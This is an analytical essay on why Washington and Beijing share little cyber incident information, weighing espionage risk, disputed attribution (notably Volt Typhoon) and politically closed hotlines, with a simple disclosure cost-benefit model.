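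That solution would be hard to copy between Washington and Beijing. A government with evidence of a hidden reactor can give it to the atomic agency rather than to the country that built the reactor. On a direct line between two rivals, the receiver is often the suspect, and no third party checks the evidence. Even a neutral body might leak. An official at one international organisation told Carnegie and Carson that its members expect a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. The members could tolerate this because the system still kept most other countries out. But the United States and China would each want such a body mainly to keep its secrets from the other.

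Carnegie and Carson's argument also fits incident sharing less closely than the shared vocabulary suggests. They wrote about governments that want to expose a violation, whereas a utility that sends out indicators usually wants help. Their account of the downsides of disclosure applies almost unchanged, but the benefit has to be redefined.

### When sharing pays

The following calculation is an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that American officials are deciding whether to tell Beijing about an intrusion. If a third party was responsible, sharing brings a benefit *b*, such as a disconnected server or a matching case in China. If China was responsible, sharing brings a cost *c*, because the intruder learns what the defenders know. The officials think there is a probability *p* that China did it. On average, sharing pays when

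(1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c*, which is the same as *p* < *b* / (*b* + *c*).

With *b* = 1 and *c* = 4, the threshold is 20%. If the officials put the chance that China did it at 10%, they expect to gain 0.9 and lose 0.4, so they should share. At 20%, the expected gain and loss are equal. At 50%, they expect a net loss of 1.5.

The point at which sharing becomes self-defeating depends on the kind of information. A bare notice helps only a little but reveals even less, while full forensic findings help more than a list of indicators but reveal far more.

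| What the sender shares | Benefit *b* | Cost *c* | Share if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare notice | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| Indicators of compromise | 1 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Full forensic findings | 2 | 18 | 0.1 |

Based on these numbers, if American officials thought there was a 30% chance that China had broken into Lakeshore, they would send only a notice. They would send the indicators only once they thought the chance was below 20%.

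The threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit, so removing details from a report helps only if it reduces the harm by a larger proportion than the benefit. Halving both leaves the threshold unchanged. This is a numerical version of Carnegie and Carson's objection to sharing bare conclusions.

Indicators go stale, so officials who wait until they are sure who was behind an intrusion may have little left worth sending. But sharing also does less harm once the defenders have thrown the intruder out. When Lakeshore resets its passwords and unplugs the gateway, the intruder can see that someone has noticed him, and a notice to Beijing the next morning adds little to what he already knows.

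A foreign intelligence service is an unlikely suspect when an intruder leaves a ransom note, but a much more likely one when the intruder spends five months quietly mapping the controls of a power grid and asks for no money. So *p* tends to be highest in the cases where a misunderstanding between the two governments would be most dangerous. In those cases, the model implies that a government should disclose nothing, except perhaps that the incident happened.

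### What the Symantec finding adds

The security company Symantec found that hackers linked to China had used tools linked to the NSA. Symantec's *Buckeye* describes how a spying group of that name attacked a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016 with a version of DoublePulsar, a tool that gives hackers a secret way back into a computer. An hour later, the group used the same method against an educational institution in Belgium. DoublePulsar belonged to the Equation Group, security companies' name for a set of very skilled hackers. Buckeye had been using the tool for a year before the public first saw it in April 2017, when an unknown party calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked it.

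CBS News noted that Symantec makes a practice of not naming countries, but others named them. CERT-EU (2019), which handles incidents for European Union institutions, called Buckeye a Chinese group and the tool NSA-associated. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak* reported that researchers had linked the group to the Ministry of State Security.

Outsiders don't know how Buckeye got the tool. Symantec thought the technical evidence best supported the possibility that Buckeye saw an Equation Group attack, recorded the network traffic, and built its own version from that. It found less support for theft from a badly protected server or a leak by an insider. Buckeye never used the Equation Group's software for managing its tools, which suggests that Buckeye had only a few pieces. But its version of DoublePulsar worked on newer Windows systems than the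 leaked one and had an extra layer that hid the code. Symantec thought the original developers might have written that layer, which would be harder to explain if Buckeye built its copy from scratch, though it could have captured a newer version.

If the traffic theory is right, a skilled intelligence service can build a working attack tool from the traces of someone else's attack. Buckeye also added its own exploit for a Windows flaw that Microsoft did not fix until March 2019. Together with BYZANTINE CANDOR, the case suggests that both governments learn from what they see of each other's operations.

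The Buckeye case is weaker evidence about sharing, because no one sent the group a report. Buckeye probably learned from observing an attack, and to avoid that risk, a government has to attack less or hide its tools better. But a full forensic report may contain the same raw material: samples of malicious code and recordings of network traffic. If the United States sent China such a report about a criminal gang, a Chinese intelligence service could reuse the gang's methods against someone else.

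This adds a harm, *d*, that the simple model leaves out because it arises even when the receiver is innocent. Sharing is then worthwhile only when *p* is below (*b* − *d*) / (*b* + *c*). With the earlier values for indicators and a *d* of 0.5, the threshold drops from 0.2 to 0.1. If *d* is as large as *b*, sharing is never worthwhile, even when the sender is certain that criminals were responsible. This is probably true of details of an unfixed vulnerability.

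### How Washington decides whether to disclose a flaw

The American government faces a similar trade-off when one of its agencies finds a zero-day. It can tell the maker, who will write a fix, or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to break into foreign computers. Officials decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), whose current charter the White House published in November 2017.

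An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which informs the other agencies. Those with an interest say whether they want to disclose the flaw or keep it secret. The case then goes to a board whose members come from the intelligence agencies, the military, the police, and civilian departments such as Commerce and the Treasury. They ask how widely people use the product, how likely someone else is to find the same flaw, and how much harm that person could do. They weigh these risks against what spies or investigators would lose by disclosing the flaw, and also consider the effects on American companies and on relations with other countries. If the members can't agree, they vote, and an agency that objects can take the dispute to the National Security Council. Each year the board reviews the flaws it has kept secret.

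The government has published little about the results of this process. It disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in fiscal year 2023, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were cases from earlier years that the board had reconsidered, so the government had held at least ten flaws for some time before disclosing them. The intelligence agencies do not record how many of the 39 the makers fixed. Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* pointed out that the government did not reveal how many it had kept, and without that number outsiders cannot tell whether the process favors disclosure or secrecy. Some flaws never reach the board, for example because a seller or foreign partner supplied them under a confidentiality agreement.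 The rules are also easy to change. A critic quoted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) called them "policy not law" and said any administration could rewrite them.

Keeping a flaw secret is also risky, because someone may steal it. Attackers used some of the tools leaked by the Shadow Brokers to carry out WannaCry and NotPetya, two worldwide outbreaks in 2017 that each caused billions of dollars in damage, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019).

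When the board decides to disclose a flaw, China benefits too, because the maker's fix goes to Chinese customers as well as American ones. No official in Washington has to contact Beijing. Telling the maker first also removes most of the risk, since the maker can prepare a fix before China learns of the flaw, although Microsoft's programme for sharing vulnerabilities early with security companies and China's 2021 reporting rule can both weaken that protection. Warning Beijing directly about an unfixed flaw would give Chinese users little extra help while giving Chinese intelligence a head start.

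AI may be changing the calculation because it finds flaws quickly. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, describes how faster discovery could leave government hackers with fewer flaws to use. Jason Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argue that the coming flood of vulnerabilities requires changes to the process. Carnegie and Carson had already noted that a government gives up little by disclosing a secret that will come out anyway. If someone else's software is likely to find a flaw next month, the NSA loses only a month's use of it by reporting it today.

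### Criminals and published indicators

One objection to the spying view is that criminals, whom both governments say they oppose, cause much of the harm. Google's *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* counted 12 zero-days used that year by Chinese espionage groups and 10 used by financially motivated groups. If these groups were the only suspects and each zero-day were equally likely to be the one found, an American defender who found a zero-day in use would start with *p* at 12/22, or about 0.55. Under the illustrative numbers, that is too high to justify sharing indicators but low enough to justify a bare notice.

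But zero-days are an unusual sample. Most criminals rely on stolen passwords and flaws that software makers fixed long ago. For an ordinary ransom attack, *p* is probably well below 0.1, and both sides should gain from exchanging nearly everything except unfixed vulnerabilities. The objection therefore narrows the spying view more than it refutes it. A supporter can accept that information about crime is safe to share, but must then explain why so little of it seems to cross. One possible explanation is that crime and spying overlap. Some American officials suspected that the OPM intruders were contractors acting on their own, and a government that isn't sure whether a criminal also works for its rival may treat him as if he does.

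Published warnings are a bigger problem for the view. In October, the NSA (2026) joined the FBI and others in publishing an advisory on hackers linked to the Chinese government, including technical details that anyone in Beijing could read. The agencies believed that China was behind the activity, so *p* was close to 1, and under the simple model they should have said nothing.

The model's result is wrong here because it includes only what Beijing might do in return. A public warning also helps defenders at home and in allied countries, whoever the intruder is. If 50 utilities each gain 0.1 from reading it, the total gain of 5 exceeds the loss of 4, so publishing is worthwhile even if China is certainly responsible. Sending the same contents privately to Beijing would bring the full loss and help none of those utilities. This would explain why American agencies publicize Chinese operations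 but rarely give the details to the Chinese government first.

Governments regularly let an intruder learn what they have found when enough other people need to know, so the claim that sharing defeats itself is too strong as a general rule. Governments can also choose when to disclose and withhold details that would expose a source. The claim holds better for unpublished information, such as fresh indicators, full forensic findings and anything learned by breaking into the other side's computers.

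Sometimes a government may even want the culprit to know. Telling Beijing that its hackers have been found in the American power grid could persuade it to withdraw them, in which case *c* is negative and the notice is worth sending at any value of *p*. The Americans who raised Volt Typhoon with Chinese officials in Geneva in 2024 presumably hoped for something like this. They also risked little by raising it, because the Five Eyes had published technical details of the campaign the year before.

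### What the view predicts

If spying is the main obstacle, the two governments can be expected to share information about crimes by third parties but withhold unpublished details of operations that either of them might have carried out. Relations between their leaders should make little difference. Chinese police would answer a request about a ransomware gang's server even when relations were bad, and neither side would hand over forensic findings on a suspected state intrusion, even soon after a friendly summit.

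The part about relations looks doubtful, because China suspended legal assistance in August 2022 over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, not over spying. A supporter of the spying view could reply that the cooperation was by then worth so little that Beijing lost almost nothing by suspending it. Only the two governments' unpublished records of requests and answers could settle that.

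## The view that the two sides cannot agree on who did it

The spying explanation depends on *p*, the chance that the other government was behind an intrusion. American and Chinese officials estimate *p* separately, partly from secret evidence, and in public they nearly always give opposite answers. The second explanation is that this disagreement stops them from sharing information. If the US government has blamed China for an intrusion, asking the Chinese police for help with it repeats the accusation, and a Chinese official who helps appears to accept the accusation.

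### From a malicious file to an accusation

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe attribution as work on three levels. Technicians establish how the intrusion worked, analysts combine their findings with other information into competing explanations, and senior officials judge who was responsible and why. The answers become less certain from one level to the next. For example, a log file can show which command an intruder typed but not what the intruder wanted.

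In the Lakeshore case, investigators would start with technical traces such as the malicious file. Code is a strong clue if only one group has ever used it, and nearly useless if anyone can download it. Even rare code can mislead, because an investigator who had recognised DoublePulsar on the Hong Kong target's computers in March 2016 would reasonably have suspected the NSA, but the intruder was Buckeye, the group linked to China.

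They would then examine the three servers. Intruders often reuse servers to save effort, so a server used in an earlier break-in connects the two cases. A rented server also leaves registration records. If those records are in Shanghai, the Americans need Chinese help to read them. Lin notes in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* that investigators who are refused help abroad may hack into the foreign computer instead.

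An intruder's targets and working hours also help identify who is responsible. A thief can sell credit card numbers but not a map of Lakeshore's breaker controls, so an interest in the map points towards a government. According to the American indictment of 2014, the five Chinese officers' servers were active during Shanghai office hours and inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. Rid and Buchanan warn that such patterns are easy to fake, as are language settings and foreign words in the code.

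A good security company could do most of this. Intelligence agencies add secret evidence from intercepted calls, informants and access to the suspect's own computers. In the late 1990s, intruders stole data from the Pentagon and NASA in a campaign known as Moonlight Maze. Military investigators checked satellite pictures of suspected buildings for newly installed communications equipment. Rid and Buchanan report that sources beyond the digital traces allowed the Americans to blame the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

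Finally, someone has to decide whether to name the culprit. American intelligence agencies rate their confidence in a judgement as low, moderate or high, and they acknowledge that even a high-confidence judgement may be wrong. Lin argues that leaders usually want more confidence before acting against a powerful country than against a weak one, and more before a military strike than before a diplomatic protest.

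A rival can easily dismiss an attribution. The published evidence could often have been faked, and the accuser will not show the rest. Both objections can be correct even when the accusation is true. When Washington blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, critics called the public evidence weak and suspected a disgruntled employee. Lin cites reports that the attribution relied partly on monitoring tools the Americans had placed in advance, which they could hardly reveal.

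Friendly governments sometimes take such claims on trust. During the Cuban missile crisis, the French president Charles de Gaulle declined to look at the American photographs and said that Kennedy's word was enough. Lin doubts that even allies would often do this today, and China has no reason to.

### Which machine, which person, which government

Lin uses an invented case to separate three questions that people often treat as one. George, a Chinese citizen in Greece, breaks into a Pentagon computer in San Francisco through a computer in Arkansas. The Arkansas computer belongs to Karen, who is 84 and knows nothing about the break-in. George belongs to a Russian crime gang whose leader is a friend of a Russian intelligence officer. The officer had complained to the leader over dinner about activity at the San Francisco site.

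The machines are Karen's computer and the one in Greece, and the person is George. The Greek, Chinese or Russian government could be responsible, or no government may be. More forensic work would not settle which, because the answer also depends on what makes a state responsible for a hacker, and governments have not agreed on that. Lin uses Jason Healey's scale of state responsibility, which runs from states that forbid hacking but can't stop it, through those that tolerate, encourage or direct it, to those that do it themselves.

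On this scale, the two governments could agree that contractors acting on their own had carried out the OPM breach and still disagree about blame. A government that holds states responsible for hacking they tolerate or encourage would blame China, while one that holds states responsible only for hacking they order would call the breach a crime by the contractors.

The answers also serve different purposes. To stop the damage, Lakeshore's engineers need only identify the machine, since they can block its address without knowing who is using it. A prosecutor needs to identify that person. Only a government that wants to punish or deter another government needs to know who ordered the intrusion, and Washington and Beijing are least likely to agree on that question.

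### How hard attribution is

In 2010, the American deputy defence secretary William Lynn said that a missile comes with a return address, whereas a computer virus generally does not. Many people concluded that attribution was close to impossible. Rid and Buchanan write that attribution "is what states make of it". They treat it as a matter of degree rather than simple success or failure, depending on the investigators' skill, the time they have and how careful the intruder was.

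Much of their optimism comes from intruders' mistakes. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike traced a hacker known online as "cpyy" through registration records to a photo album. A folder labelled "office" contained pictures of military hats and of a Shanghai building that the researcher identified as the headquarters of a Chinese army unit. In 2013 another company, Mandiant, connected a long spying campaign to a different army unit in the city. It acknowledged one other possibility, that a secret organisation of Chinese speakers had been running the same kind of campaign right outside the unit's gates.

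The political scientist Jon Lindsay took the argument further in *Tipping the Scales* (2015), arguing that serious attacks are easier to attribute than petty ones. An attacker needs long preparation and more people to damage a well-defended, complicated target, so he has more chances to make a mistake. The victim also has more reason to spend heavily on finding him. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, fits this reasoning. Rid and Buchanan point out that its makers would have needed centrifuges of the same type to test it on, which few governments could have obtained.

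However, the states that can mount serious attacks are also the best at hiding them. Rid and Buchanan expect attribution to take longer as the adversary becomes more skilled. Lin sees speed as the main difficulty, because investigators can often reach high confidence after weeks or months, but rarely during a crisis.

Lindsay's argument is about what the victim can find out, and it doesn't show that the victim can convince anyone else, least of all the culprit. Rid and Buchanan believe that only states have the sources to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty, and those sources are mostly secret. So in some of the most serious cases, the US government may be very sure who did it but willing to show little of its evidence.

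Research since then has moved from whether governments can identify an intruder to whether they should name him. Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, list several purposes for naming an intruder, including setting rules of conduct, deterring him, disrupting his work and prompting defenders to fix their systems. They cite a Columbia University study of nine hacking groups, which found that exposure interrupted the groups' operations but did not deter them. Naming also carries risks, and Egloff and Smeets list telling the adversary privately as one alternative.

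Several scholars also want accusers to explain their accusations better. According to the University of Oxford, Egloff has written that public attributions often lack transparency and that outsiders often can't verify them. The Internet Governance Project's *Understanding transnational attribution* similarly criticizes claims that rest on intelligence a state won't share. In 2012 the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, proposed an international body to judge such cases, and Microsoft proposed another in 2016. Microsoft wanted all five permanent members of the UN Security Council represented, which would put American and Chinese experts on the same panel, but the panel could not make either government hand over its evidence.

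Uncertainty about who carried out an attack can also affect who attacks. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who sees an imperfect signal of who attacked. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, he becomes the natural suspect, so the others have less to fear and become more aggressive too. Applied to China, this supports part of Beijing's complaint, because other intruders have more reason to look Chinese once everyone expects Chinese hackers. The support is limited, since the natural suspect in the model earns his reputation by attacking more.

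### The American account of Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is the best test of the attribution view, because the two governments have each published a full account and the accounts cannot both be true. Microsoft, which named the group, published a report on it on 24 May 2023, the same day as the Five Eyes advisory. The report described a state-sponsored group based in China that got in through internet-facing devices such as firewalls and hid its traffic by passing it through hacked routers in homes and small offices. Once inside, the intruders mostly used administrative tools already on the victim's computers, a method called "living off the land", so they left few malicious files for investigators to compare with earlier cases.

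Microsoft at first said that the group typically focused on espionage, but by early 2024 American officials were describing a more dangerous threat to critical infrastructure. On 31 January the heads of the FBI, CISA and other agencies testified to Congress about it, and the Justice Department announced that it had deleted malicious software from hundreds of hijacked routers. A week later, American agencies and their allies said that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations and had kept access to some victims for at least five years.

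The agencies inferred the group's purpose from its choice of targets. A water utility holds few secrets worth years of effort, so they concluded that spying could not explain the intrusions. They judged with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt these systems in a crisis or a war with the United States. The absence of ransom demands also makes ordinary criminals a less likely explanation. But intent is the least certain part of attribution, and the agencies did not explain in the published documents how they had traced the group to the Chinese state.

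### The Chinese counter-claim

China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC) focused its criticism on that gap. In *Volt Typhoon* (2024), published on 15 April, CVERC searched VirusTotal, Google's public service for scanning suspicious files, for the 29 distinct file fingerprints in the Microsoft report and the Five Eyes advisory. It found 13. VirusTotal linked these files to five internet addresses, all of which also appeared in a security company's report on a ransomware gang called Dark Power.

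CVERC concluded that Volt Typhoon was more likely a criminal group. It added that Dark Power also used living-off-the-land methods, that ransomware gangs had attacked several Pacific island countries, and that a telecoms company in Guam had been attacked in March 2023. Guam mattered because the New York Times had reported that American intelligence found the intruders in telecoms networks there. The same day, according to Global Times, the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian repeated the Dark Power finding and said the group had no state sponsor.

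The technical argument is weak. Two programs that contact the same address may have different owners, because many harmless programs may contact it too. The five addresses appear to belong to Microsoft and to two companies that deliver web content for thousands of customers. Windows computers contact such addresses routinely, and VirusTotal records that traffic whenever it runs a suspicious file. If so, CVERC linked the programs using traffic that could also appear in the records of unrelated files.

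CVERC had a stronger case when it complained that Microsoft and the Five Eyes had labelled the group Chinese without explaining why. A reader with only the two documents of May 2023 could not have checked the conclusion. CVERC also found no link between those documents and the malicious software on the hijacked routers, which another American company, Lumen, had attributed to the same group. Lumen relied on similarities in method and equipment, so this doesn't refute its attribution, but outsiders had to take the connection largely on trust.

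The rest of CVERC's case was that the agencies had invented a Chinese threat to get more money. The congressional hearing took place five days before the president's budget was due, and the budget request that followed did raise CISA's funding by $103 million, or less than 4%, to $3 billion. But agencies have the same reason to publicise real threats as invented ones, so the timing does little to show whether the intrusions happened.

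Two more reports followed in 2024. In July, according to Xinhua's *Report uncovers real intention behind US 'Volt Typhoon' misinformation campaign* (2024), the Chinese investigators added that American agencies wanted Congress to renew Section 702, a law that allows surveillance without a warrant. In October, CVERC (2024) accused the United States of using a toolkit that plants false clues to make American attacks look like someone else's, and called the Volt Typhoon story a "political farce". The Hacker News (2024) reported CVERC's claim that the American base in Guam had attacked China and South-East Asia and was never a victim.

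These claims are hard to reconcile. If Dark Power carried out the intrusions, there were real victims, and Washington named the wrong culprit rather than inventing the whole story. CVERC could answer that American agencies knowingly blamed China for a gang's crimes, but it would then need evidence of what the agencies knew, and arguments about budgets do not provide it.

SentinelOne's *China’s Influence Ops* interprets the third report as an attempt to weaken support for American surveillance, distract from Chinese spying in Europe and push foreign technology out of Chinese government systems. That may be right, but it is an argument from motive by an American company that sells protection against hackers, and Chinese officials could dismiss it as easily as Americans dismiss CVERC.

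### What American officials heard in Geneva

Security Affairs' *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure* quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of the Geneva talks in December 2024. According to that account, Wang Lei of the Chinese foreign ministry indicated that the intrusions resulted from American military support for Taiwan. Neither he nor his colleagues directly said that China was responsible, but the American officials present, and others who heard about the meeting later, took the remark as confirmation.

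The remarks surprised the American officials because Chinese officials had usually blamed criminals or accused Washington of inventing things, according to the Benton Institute's summary, *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*. The passages quoted in Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* are more cautious than the headlines. They describe the remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous" and say that most, but not all, of the American delegation heard a tacit admission.

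The whole account comes from unnamed current and former American officials who already believed that China was responsible. Wang may have meant only that a country that arms Taiwan should expect trouble. Still, the Americans' reading would explain Chinese behaviour. Hidden access to American power and water systems can deter Washington from defending Taiwan only if Washington knows about the access and believes it is Chinese. A public admission would invite retaliation and embarrass Beijing abroad. A private hint combined with public denials would convey the threat while avoiding both.

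If this reading is right, the two governments disagreed about what to say in public, not about who was behind Volt Typhoon, and better forensic evidence would not have changed that. Lin argued in 2016 that no amount of published evidence is likely to make a state admit to something when doing so would be against its interests.

### China's accusations against the United States

The United States has accused China of the Volt Typhoon campaign, commercial theft, for which it has issued indictments, and the Salt Typhoon campaign against telecoms companies. A White House official told Fortune (2024) that Salt Typhoon had affected a few dozen countries at most. China now makes accusations of its own. *Striking the Right Balance* (Rupp, 2024) counts China and Russia among the states that have taken up public attribution. In December 2024, China's national CERT said that American hackers had stolen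 trade secrets from Chinese technology companies, Reuters (2024) reported. Washington had spent a decade accusing China of the same kind of theft. In April 2025, police in Harbin put three people on a wanted list, saying they worked for the NSA and had attacked systems used for the Asian Winter Games.

The most detailed recent charge came in October 2025, when the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an. The centre keeps China's official time, which telephone networks, banks and power grids use to stay synchronised. According to the ministry, the NSA began in March 2022 by exploiting a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service to steal data from employees. The ministry said the agency used stolen passwords to get into the centre's computers in 2023, and deployed 42 hacking tools against its internal networks between August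 2023 and June 2024.

The ministry said it had irrefutable evidence. In a published technical analysis, the national CERT likened one of the tools to DanderSpritz, which is NSA software. But the Shadow Brokers had leaked DanderSpritz in 2017, so by 2022 any skilled group could have copied it. The ministry may well have had better evidence that it kept secret, for the same reasons the NSA would. American officials neither confirmed nor denied the operation.

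The charge is plausible. The files that Edward Snowden leaked show that the NSA broke into Chinese computers, and a national time service would be an attractive target for any state preparing for a conflict. Breaking into it would be legitimate national security work, not commercial theft, under Washington's own distinction. But an American who finds the Chinese evidence thin is much like a Chinese reader of the Volt Typhoon advisory. Both can see some technical traces and a confident conclusion, and both have to trust a foreign intelligence service for the steps between them.

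### Warnings that name nobody

Two governments that disagree about blame can still warn each other, because a request to disconnect a server identifies a machine without naming the person or government responsible. In the Lakeshore case, the Chinese CERT could comply without conceding anything, and Washington could still make an accusation later.

A notice that doesn't name a culprit can still imply an accusation. If American officials had already told Congress that China was attacking power companies, Chinese officials would know what a message about a power company implied. A notice sent on the first morning, before anyone has named a suspect, is easier to accept than the same notice sent a month after a press conference. Early notice is also more useful technically, because the indicators are fresh.

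History partly supports this view. China suspended the working group in 2014 after American prosecutors named five officers, and the two governments made their most detailed plans for exchanging software samples in 2016, under an agreement that required neither to admit anything. But the 2022 suspension followed a visit to Taiwan, not a dispute over a hacker's identity. And if leaving out blame were enough to let the two sides exchange technical warnings, they should have exchanged many by now, yet the public documents from 2016 contain little evidence that they did.

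Confidential talks like the Geneva meeting can get around a public disagreement only while both sides keep them confidential. If Chinese officials will hint in private at what they deny in public, the two sides could use a confidential channel to discuss even who was at fault. But American officials described the Geneva meeting to a newspaper within months, and a Chinese diplomat who sees a guarded remark reported in a headline as an admission will probably say less next time.

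If the attribution view is right, notices that blame no one would cross more easily than findings of fault. The CERTs would handle requests about particular servers fairly routinely, while the accused government would deny or ignore formal conclusions about who ordered an intrusion. The spying view differs on fresh, unpublished indicators from an intrusion that either state might have carried out. The sender would share these after removing any mention of a culprit if disputed blame were the main obstacle, but would still hold them back if the main obstacle were spying.

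## The view that politics and bureaucracy close the channels

China stopped helping American prosecutors because Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022. Spying and disputed attribution don't explain that decision. The third explanation for the lack of sharing, which starts from cases like this, holds that the channels exist and could carry useful information, but that leaders treat contact as a reward and silence as a penalty. On this view, the officials below them may not speak until the leaders have decided, so whether a warning gets through depends more on when it is sent than on what it contains.

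Most of the evidence comes from military and diplomatic hotlines, which the two governments have had for much longer than any cyber channel. American officials have often described what happened when they called.

### Unanswered calls

In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Washington said it was an accident. The two governments had announced a secure telephone line between their presidents a year earlier, but *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports that President Jiang Zemin refused to take President Clinton's call for several days and suspended military contacts. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane over the South China Sea, killing the Chinese pilot. The American ambassador in Beijing waited 12 hours for the foreign ministry to answer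 his call.

In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington said the balloon was spying, and Beijing said it was studying the weather. Within hours Lloyd Austin, the American defence secretary, tried to reach his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, on a crisis line. Wei declined, and his ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023).

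Under a 2008 agreement on the defence line, one capital requests a call and the other has 48 hours or more to respond before senior officials talk over an encrypted connection, though they may talk at once if they wish. The equipment evidently worked. David Sedney, who negotiated the system for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. But when the Americans raised anything sensitive, he said, the staff promised to call back once their leaders were ready, and then nothing happened.

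Ely Ratner, an assistant defence secretary, told the Senate that China opens and shuts these lines to show pleasure or displeasure. He was describing a rival, but the Chinese ministry's remark about the atmosphere supports his claim.

These episodes are an imperfect guide to cyber incidents, because each time Beijing believed the caller had wronged it. If Lakeshore Power, the fictional utility, suffered a break-in, the Americans would be calling as victims. In a slightly closer case from 2016, a Chinese vessel seized an American underwater drone, acknowledged radio messages asking for it back, and then ignored them. But China was a party to that dispute too, not a bystander whom the victim was asking for help.

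### Why Chinese officials wait

Freeman and McFarland attribute much of the delay to how the Chinese state works. Orders and information mostly flow down from the top, and officials outside the highest posts have little authority to make decisions. A lower-level official who deals directly with a foreign government also risks being accused of foreign influence. So nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have consulted the relevant party and state bodies and settled on a response, which may take days or longer. Comparing the two militaries in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*, Victor Cha of CSIS says Americans mainly try to avoid escalation, whereas the impulse in the Chinese system is to avoid blame.

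Suppose that on the morning after Lakeshore's power cut, the American CERT asks its Chinese counterpart to disconnect the server in Shanghai. An engineer could do it in minutes, but he might later have to explain why he acted on an American request, and he would be in serious trouble if the server turned out to belong to the Ministry of State Security. It is safer to ask his superior, who has the same reason to ask someone else. The request is too sensitive for a junior official to approve but too minor to take to a national leader, so it could easily go unanswered until the intruder has moved to another server.

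Leaders can prevent this by giving permission in advance. The guidelines on requests for help that ministers approved in December 2015 could have worked this way, as long as leaders kept supporting them. Freeman and McFarland also discuss a proposal by Christian Ruhl, a specialist in global risks, for a text-based hotline that lets the receiver acknowledge a message without formally replying. A junior official could then confirm receiving a warning without committing the government to anything.

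These remedies would help only if the officials want to answer but lack permission, and some delay seems to be deliberate. According to Freeman and McFarland, Chinese strategists write about crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain bargaining power. Pacific Forum (2022) likewise describes Beijing as stalling until it has the most leverage over Washington.

### The American share of the problem

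The United States also withholds contact. After the balloon appeared, it postponed a visit to Beijing by Secretary of State Antony Blinken that was meant to improve relations. American officials could fairly reply that postponing a visit is less dangerous than ignoring a crisis line, but both governments responded to the balloon by refusing to talk.

The American government also finds it hard to promise how all its agencies will behave. The State Department led the 2013 cyber working group, and the Justice Department brought the charges that ended it. Americans value prosecutors who do not take orders from diplomats, but a Chinese official in the talks sees one government discussing hacking in private while preparing an indictment.

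Chinese experts had trouble with this division of authority when three RAND researchers interviewed them in Beijing in May 2015. The Pentagon's new cyber strategy alarmed them, according to *Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace* (Harold, Libicki and Cevallos 2016). They preferred a 2011 White House strategy and wanted to know how far American policy had changed. The researchers suggested that the strategies might differ because many agencies had negotiated the White House document while the Pentagon had produced its own alone, but the experts did not seem convinced.

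Disagreements in Washington have continued under President Trump. In November 2026, Kommersant's *WSJ* (2026) relayed an American report of months of infighting over China policy, including over how strictly to limit access to Nvidia's chips. In ChinaTalk's *Party Time! Jon Czin on US-China 2025 and 2026*, Czin, a former China director at the National Security Council, describes competing factions in a "mosh pit".

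Staff turnover also disrupts the channels. Trump removed several National Security Council and Commerce Department officials who favoured tighter technology controls on China, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *A New and Dangerous Era for US-China Ties*. Beijing may have welcomed those removals, but CSIS reports cuts across the American government to the working-level staff who know whom to call and what the last agreement said. Turnover in China is at least as disruptive, since Xi has purged several members of the commission that runs the armed forces. Freeman and McFarland suggest that Washington appoint a nonpartisan coordinator for China who would stay in place when administrations change.

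American penalties have continued during the friendlier period too. In October 2026, between Xi's visit to Washington in September and Trump's visit to Shenzhen in November, the Justice Department announced that it had seized seven internet domains. A day after the presidents met in Shenzhen, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that new American curbs on AI chips could test the improved relations. Jia Qingguo, a professor at Peking University, had warned in February that Congress, American bureaucrats, allies or Taiwan could easily upset relations, according to Pekingnology's *Jia Qingguo*.

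But such measures do not always close channels. The threat of sanctions in 2015 seems to have helped produce the agreement between Obama and Xi. From Washington's perspective, giving up penalties to keep talks going might leave less to talk about.

### The Chinese case

Beijing's argument begins with unequal power. Harold and colleagues describe unofficial talks between CSIS and a Chinese state think tank in which the Chinese participants listed ways their country depended on American technology. Their credit card and airline booking systems were in the United States, and their offices ran on Microsoft software. They remembered a 2008 Microsoft update that had turned many Chinese screens dark, and a 2012 case in which Microsoft had persuaded an American court to shut down a Chinese website. People who saw their position this way had little sympathy for American complaints about hacking, and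 the Snowden disclosures can only have reduced it.

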